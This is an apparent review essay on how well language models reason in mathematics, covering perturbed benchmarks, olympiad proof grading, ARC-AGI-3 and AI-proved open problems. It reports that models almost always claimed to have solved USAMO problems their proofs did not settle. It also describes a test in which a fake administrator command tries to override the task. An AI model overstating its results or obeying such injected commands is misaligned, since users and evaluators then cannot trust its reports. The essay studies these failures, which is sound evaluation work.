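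Excluding refusals would also be somewhat unfair, because Claude may have refused the hardest rewritings and answered the easy ones. It would be best to report refusals separately and compare models on the prompts that all of them answered. The main chart shades refusals and failed answers alike, so it does not show Claude's accuracy on the prompts it attempted. A refusal is still a failure for someone who needs an answer, but Claude's 52 points reflect its filters and are almost no evidence about its reasoning.

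### How the token limit enters the score

Each answer could be at most 32,000 tokens long, including the model's reasoning, and any answer that reached the limit counted as wrong. The model has to use some of those tokens to decode a scrambled problem, which leaves fewer for the mathematics than an ordinary problem would. Output limits caused a similar argument over the Tower of Hanoi.

On the rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved nothing. As many as 84% of its answers could have hit the 32,000-token limit (27,000/32,000), so the limit might explain most of these failures. Golikov and colleagues think the model was stuck in unproductive loops, in which case more tokens would not have helped. A rerun with a higher limit could test this, and they allowed 128,000 tokens in another experiment.

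The 32,000-token limit can explain much less of Qwen3-30B's failure. When the problem text snaked up and down the columns, the model averaged 13,000 tokens per answer and solved about 1% of the problems. At that average, at most 41% of its answers could have reached the limit, even if all the others were empty, so at least 58% were wrong for some other reason.

### How the splitting of text enters the score

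Language models process text as tokens rather than letters. A common word like "prime" is usually a single token, while its reversal, "emirp", takes several, which have no obvious connection to the token for "prime". To put the letters back in order, a model must have learned how each token is spelled, whereas a person can see the letters.

The results suggest that the type of rewriting matters a great deal. All the models did relatively well on the word substitutions, which keep most words intact. The open-weight models did badly on reversals and grids. Qwen3-30B and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored zero when the rewriting interleaved single characters or arranged the letters in a zigzag.

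The two snake layouts give the clearest comparison. On AIME 2024, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran along the rows and 65% when it ran along the columns. Qwen3-30B's score fell from 16% to about 1%. The row layout leaves every other line as ordinary text, while the column layout breaks up almost every word. Both layouts use the same problems, so the difference in scores must come from reading the text.

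Small decoding errors also add up, as mistakes do over the moves of a long puzzle. A model that copies 99% of characters correctly has about a 5% chance of recovering a 300-character problem perfectly. A wrong digit usually changes the answer, though a wrong letter in a word may not matter.

### What remains as evidence about reasoning

If a model can't solve a problem without recovering it first, then

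chance of a right answer = chance of recovering the problem × chance of solving it once recovered.

The benchmark scores only the final answer, so it can't separate the two factors. A tester could separate them by asking the model to write out the unscrambled problem, checking the result, and then giving the model the clean text in a new prompt. Without such a check, a 47-point drop is good evidence that Qwen3-30B struggles to follow a decoding rule over several hundred characters, but it may not reflect the model's ability in competition mathematics at all.

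Following a stated rule for hundreds of steps is a kind of reasoning under the process definition, so these failures are some evidence of a limit in the models' reasoning. They resemble the failures to carry out a long list of moves in the puzzle tests. But the behavioural definition requires the changes to be irrelevant, and a change that gives the model a lot of extra work doesn't meet that requirement.

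High scores on the Robust Reasoning Benchmark don't rule out contamination. Once a model has unscrambled the text, it has the original AIME problem word for word, so a memorised answer would still be correct. The 3-point drop for GPT-5.4 is strong evidence that it can carry out unfamiliar instructions precisely. MATH-Perturb is a better test for contamination because its variants have new answers.

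Openness probably doesn't explain the gap between frontier and open-weight models on this test. The open-weight models had between 7 and 120 billion parameters, and the paper compares them with some of the strongest closed models of early 2026. A fairer test would include much larger open-weight models from the same period.

Golikov and colleagues ran one experiment without scrambling. They gave the models several ordinary AIME problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open-weight models got worse as the number of earlier problems grew, while the closed models held up better. The models had no scrambled text to decode, so the result suggests that long stretches of earlier work interfere with later work.

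The team attributes this to the models' attention mechanism. While solving the last problem, the open-weight models they examined gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention in the middle and late layers to the earlier problems. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because attention to the earlier problems may be harmless. Testing the explanation would require blocking that attention and checking whether accuracy recovered.

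### Alterations of graded severity

A single average also doesn't show how much alteration a model can tolerate. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) started from the same 100 problems as GSM-Symbolic and produced 4,473 altered versions, using seven types of alteration, each graded into five levels. A model's collapse point is the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its score on the unaltered problems. A dash means its accuracy never fell that low.

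| Alteration | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | – | – | – | – |
| Typing errors | – | – | – | 2 |
| Formatting | – | – | – | – |
| Irrelevant sentences | – | – | 1 | – |
| Padding | – | – | 3 | – |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Unanswerable questions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The two stronger models did not collapse under any change to the wording, layout or context. Stronger models were also robust on the Robust Reasoning Benchmark, but here the weaker ones withstood several kinds of alteration too. People might actually make these changes, unlike zigzag ciphers, and the problems are much easier than those on AIME.

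The last two rows measure how models handle conflicting instructions. At the highest level of conflict, the prompt contains a fake administrator's command to override the task. A model that obeys this command gets the problem wrong by following the wrong instruction, which doesn't show that it reasons badly about the math.

For the unanswerable questions, Golsefid scores a refusal as correct and a confident number as wrong. Each of the five levels covers a different reason why a question has no answer. All four models noticed missing information at least 92% of the time. When a question rested on an impossible premise, the three larger models objected only 7% or 8% of the time and otherwise usually did the arithmetic. The small Phi-4-mini objected 47% of the time. This looks like a real failure to think about what a question means, though a language model graded the answers and Golsefid did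 not check its grades against human ones.

These questions also distort the overall curve. o4-mini's accuracy over all types falls from 98% on the unaltered problems to 65% at level 5, largely because level 5 contains the impossible premises. Someone who saw only that curve might attribute the drop to heavy rewording or noise.

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, grade variants by how difficult they are for a particular model. Their program compares the model's solution to a variant with the same model's correct solutions to other variants of the problem, and searches for the variants where they differ most. These variants caused performance drops up to five times as large as randomly chosen ones did. Unusual solutions are often wrong, so the search comes close to looking for failures directly, and the result describes a model's worst case rather than its typical performance.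 The tests covered only older open-weight models, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

Altered text may also harm a model's written reasoning without changing its answer. *Brittlebench* (2026) scored this reasoning and found it got worse on average when the prompt changed. Its analysis suggests that step-by-step reasoning protects a model mainly when the alteration leaves that reasoning intact. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted a wrong calculation into a half-finished solution. Small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy, and larger ones lost much less.

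There are signs that frontier models can still fail after ordinary changes to a problem when the mathematics is hard enough. In one example from Štefánik and colleagues, GPT-5.2 always solved an olympiad problem in its original form but solved it only 60% of the time after a rewording. On another problem, typing errors cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 60% to 30%. They chose these problems, too, because the drops were large. If each rate comes from ten attempts, which seems likely because the numbers are round, a fall from six successes to three could easily be due to chance.

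## Problems with no published answer: olympiads, ARC-AGI-3 and open mathematics

Every altered problem is based on a published one, so it can be hard to tell how much the original helped the model. Testers can avoid this by using problems written after the model's training ended, or problems nobody has solved, because the model can't have memorised their answers.

A model that solves a problem with no published answer may have combined techniques it learned from similar problems, as people do. It may also have needed thousands of attempts or guidance from a mathematician. If developers announce only the successes, outsiders can't tell how often their models fail.

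### Full proofs at the 2025 olympiads

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) admits students who did well in earlier competitions, including AIME. Its six problems require full proofs. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, began testing reasoning models on that year's problems within hours of their release. At the time, leading models scored about as well as top human contestants on competitions with numerical answers.

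An AIME answer is a single number, so a program can grade it. One of the USAMO problems shows what that kind of grading misses. It asks for all positive whole numbers *k* that make

(1/(*n* + 1)) × (C(*n*, 0)<sup>*k*</sup> + C(*n*, 1)<sup>*k*</sup> + … + C(*n*, *n*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

a whole number for every positive *n*, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. For *n* = 2 the expression is (1 + 2<sup>*k*</sup> + 1)/3, which gives 4/3, 2, 10/3 and 6 as *k* goes from 1 to 4. Odd values of *k* fail immediately, and one might guess that all even values work. The guess is right, and a program that checked only the final answer would give it full marks. But the hard part is to prove that even values work for every *n*, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on this problem.

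Petrov's team used four judges with olympiad experience, two for each problem. They gave partial credit according to a fixed scheme. On Problem 1, for example, a correct formula for the digits of a number earned one point, rewriting it in a form that can be bounded earned three, the bound itself earned two, and the last step earned one. Each model tried every problem four times. The team also had models grade the same solutions, with the scheme and a correct proof in the prompt. These are average scores out of 42:

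| Model | Human judges | o3-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 |

The seven weakest of the 11 models scored 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 solutions was perfect. Their scores were this low even though the judges gave credit for partial progress. USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems, so the stricter grading explains only part of the gap between the models' USAMO and AIME scores.

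The models' most common error was flawed logic, and they generally did well at algebra and arithmetic. They often checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern would continue, which can be enough to get a numerical answer. They also almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't. In one attempt at the problem above, QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, then gave 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning that rewards a single final answer in a box.

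Three of the four best models were released after the problems became public, so release dates rule out contamination only for Gemini's score of 10.3. Contamination could only have raised the other three scores, and they were still low.

Four months later, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal results. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, later told Epoch AI that basically every frontier model had reached gold on the last IMO.

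Petrov and colleagues suggested that training methods such as GRPO might be insufficient for rigorous proof. The IMO results show that the failure in March was not a lasting limit of language models, but they don't refute the suggestion about GRPO, since the developers may have changed their methods. The results are also hard to attribute to lucky guesses. Even if a developer let a model write many proofs of each problem, something had to pick out the good ones, and the grades o3-mini gave a few months earlier show how badly a model could do that.

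Olympiads can't test whether a model can go beyond known techniques. Quanta Magazine points out that olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, even if the contestants haven't seen them.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. The ARC Prize Foundation describes the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each of the 135 games shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn, the player can press one of a few keys or select a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

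Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 private ones to test commercial models and reserves another 55 for its competition. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. On this basis, the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, though a typical person might not finish them all.

The score depends on how many actions a player uses:

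level score = (human actions / model's actions)<sup>2</sup>.

The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level, and credit for beating it is capped. A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1% on that level. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best of four frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A model that finished only the first of five levels in every game, using three times as many actions as people, would have scored 1/15 × 1/9, or 0.7%, so the models were making almost no progress. Because the metric squares the ratio of human actions to model actions, it also makes later gains look more abrupt. A model that finishes every level scores 6% if it takes four times as many actions as people, 25%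 if it takes twice as many, and 100% if it takes the same number.

### Two test setups

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% on the same games with a "provider adapter", according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can remember between turns. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses the record when it gets long.

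*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 100%, again with a provider adapter. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% to the setup. This is partly right, since the adapter raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 points at the same level of reasoning effort. But the adapter gives the model a memory of its own thinking, which every human player has, and nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that it contains hints about the games.

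A harness can raise scores by much more than that, which is why the foundation originally refused to use one for official scores. One harness, which researchers had built around a few public games, raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. The researchers had put some of their own understanding of the games into the harness, and that understanding did not transfer to the other game.

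Memory alone probably doesn't explain Astra's result either. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar change for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. With retained reasoning and condensed records, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Its overall score tripled, but from a score that OpenAI called low.

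The adapter score measures whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game when it remembers its earlier reasoning. The standard score also depends on how well the model decides what to write down. GPT-6 Astra's standard score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, while its adapter score stayed above 98% at both. This suggests that its standard scores were lower mostly because it lost track of its own work, not because the games were too hard.

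The number of actions may matter more than either total for judging whether Astra reasons. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Blind trial and error would take far more, since the ARC Prize Foundation rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 tries. The foundation also found that Astra wrote down the rules of the games in a symbolic shorthand and used it to plan.

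The private games protect against memorised solutions, but they don't stop developers from training on similar games. The foundation thinks this happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, deliberately or not. Its evidence includes a solution in which Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number codes for colours, although the prompt had not mentioned them. To reduce this risk, the foundation made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones. Practice could still help models released months after the format became public, and specialised systems can also do well. Faisal reports that the winner of the ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56% with a program that runs offline.

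Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, was impressed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he accepts that the model builds symbolic models of the games and says the key question is how robust this ability is.

### The invariant subspace problem

Open problems in mathematics offer a stronger guarantee against contamination than a private test, because nobody has the answer. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a proof by an internal version of Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem.

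The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules that move vectors while preserving addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. For example, the operator that sends (*x*, *y*) to (2*x* + *y*, 3*y*) sends (*x*, 0) to (2*x*, 0), so the horizontal axis is invariant. When the coordinates are complex numbers, every operator on a finite-dimensional space with at least two dimensions has an invariant line.

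In infinitely many dimensions, an operator may have no invariant line. For example, the vectors in the space ℓ² are infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. The shift operator on this space puts a zero at the front of a list and moves every other entry along one place. It has no invariant line, but it turns any list that starts with zero into another list that starts with zero, so those lists form an invariant subspace. The problem is whether every bounded operator on such a space (one that stretches vectors by at most some fixed factor) has a closed invariant subspace besides zero and the whole space. A closed subspace contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its vectors.

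To show that the answer is no, one operator *T* is enough. It must have the property that, for every vector *v* except zero, combinations of

*v*, *Tv*, *T*²*v*, *T*³*v*, …

come as close as you like to every vector in the space. Any closed invariant subspace that contains *v* must contain all of these combinations and their limits, so it must be the whole space. Claude constructed an operator of this kind from linked blocks of shifts.

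Claude's proof also exists in Lean, a language that lets a small program check that every step follows from the ones before. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild in which the proof passed three separate checkers, had no missing steps and used only three standard axioms.

A proof checker doesn't verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. That mattered here because Per Enflo and Charles Read had already found counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class that includes ℓ², in the 1980s. A proof about some other Banach space would have been nothing new. The auditors therefore expanded the definitions and confirmed that the theorem is about Hilbert spaces, where the problem was still open. They also deleted the word "closed" from the statement to see whether the proof would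 still pass. It failed, as it should, because the finite linear combinations of *v*, *Tv*, *T*²*v* and so on always form a smaller invariant subspace that isn't closed.

This result is very hard to explain by memorisation. No correct answer was available to copy, and two preprints from 2023, one of them by Enflo, had claimed the opposite. The proof also meets the process definition of reasoning about as well as any written work can, since it takes valid steps toward a new goal. Claude could still have drawn on the earlier counterexamples, and a proof checker does not show how many attempts failed first.

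### Successes and attempts

Because one theorem might be an exception, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) measures the wider trend. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts how many have been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The recent rate is at least 70 times the earlier one. AI systems solved some of the recent problems themselves and heavily assisted mathematicians with others.

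A ranking by mentions is better than a list of announcements because it includes unsolved problems, but it still measures how much people discuss a problem, not its difficulty. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls a similar count, based on existing lists of open problems, a crude metric.

The count is also partial evidence against the suspicion that AI succeeds mostly by searching for counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

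Neither figure gives the failure rate per attempt. The best evidence for that rate is OpenAI's release of 6 October, which covered 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried about 4,000. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. Many of the other released results are special cases. An earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45%, which shows how much the rate depends on the choice of problems. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, though Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal at this level. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

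Before that release, outsiders had to guess at success rates. A writer at Understanding AI estimated that the rate behind an earlier set of Astra results was 1% to 5% at most. The writer also noted that AI had solved three of the 50 problems on a fixed list from FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics.

The amount of human guidance varies from case to case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November while working with internal Claude models. By contrast, OpenAI attributes almost all of its 372 results to one agent working from one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of those results, so outsiders can't check how much direction the other prompts contained.

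Known techniques clearly play a large part. Earlier, Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of the Riemann zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous bound of 41.6%. Anthropic explains that Claude combined two recent results with a paper from 2000. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises a favourite trick of his own in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems that he thinks "could not be farther apart", and he calls the solutions deeply creative. Human mathematicians also make much of their progress by finding that an old method works in an unexpected place, so relying on known techniques seems a poor reason to deny that the models were reasoning.

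A problem listed as open may already have been solved. On Thomas Bloom's website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier (Quanta Magazine, 2026). A model could have found such an answer in its training data, which is a real concern for obscure problems but a very small one for the Riemann hypothesis.

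### Memorisation and reliability

The 2026 results refute the claim that language models can only solve problems whose answers they have seen. They don't show that any particular benchmark score is free of contamination, because a model that can prove new theorems may also have memorised GSM8K.

These results are much weaker evidence that the same models would be reliable on simple altered problems. In research, one success is enough if somebody can recognise it, which Lean often makes possible, whereas every failure counts on a test of altered problems. A model could settle a famous conjecture and still get one grade-school problem in 50 wrong because of an irrelevant sentence, and those errors would not show up in a list of the conjectures it had solved.

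A test from July 2026 shows how much these abilities can differ between models. Alpöge and Anthropic's Fable 5 had found a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. According to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, the conjecture says that a polynomial map must have a polynomial inverse if a certain determinant is a nonzero constant. The counterexample is short, and checking the determinant is routine algebra.

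The blogger minimaxir (2026) asked a range of models to check the counterexample. Seven confirmed it, but five rejected it after wrongly concluding that the determinant was not constant. None of those five came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so the test is better evidence about other models than about the ones that prove theorems.

The evidence on altered problems is out of date for the strongest models. Golikov's and Štefánik's teams found that some frontier models still failed after changes to the wording or layout, but the models they tested, such as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2, came before GPT-6 Astra. Running the same tests on the newer models, with several attempts per problem and every failure reported, would measure their reliability directly.
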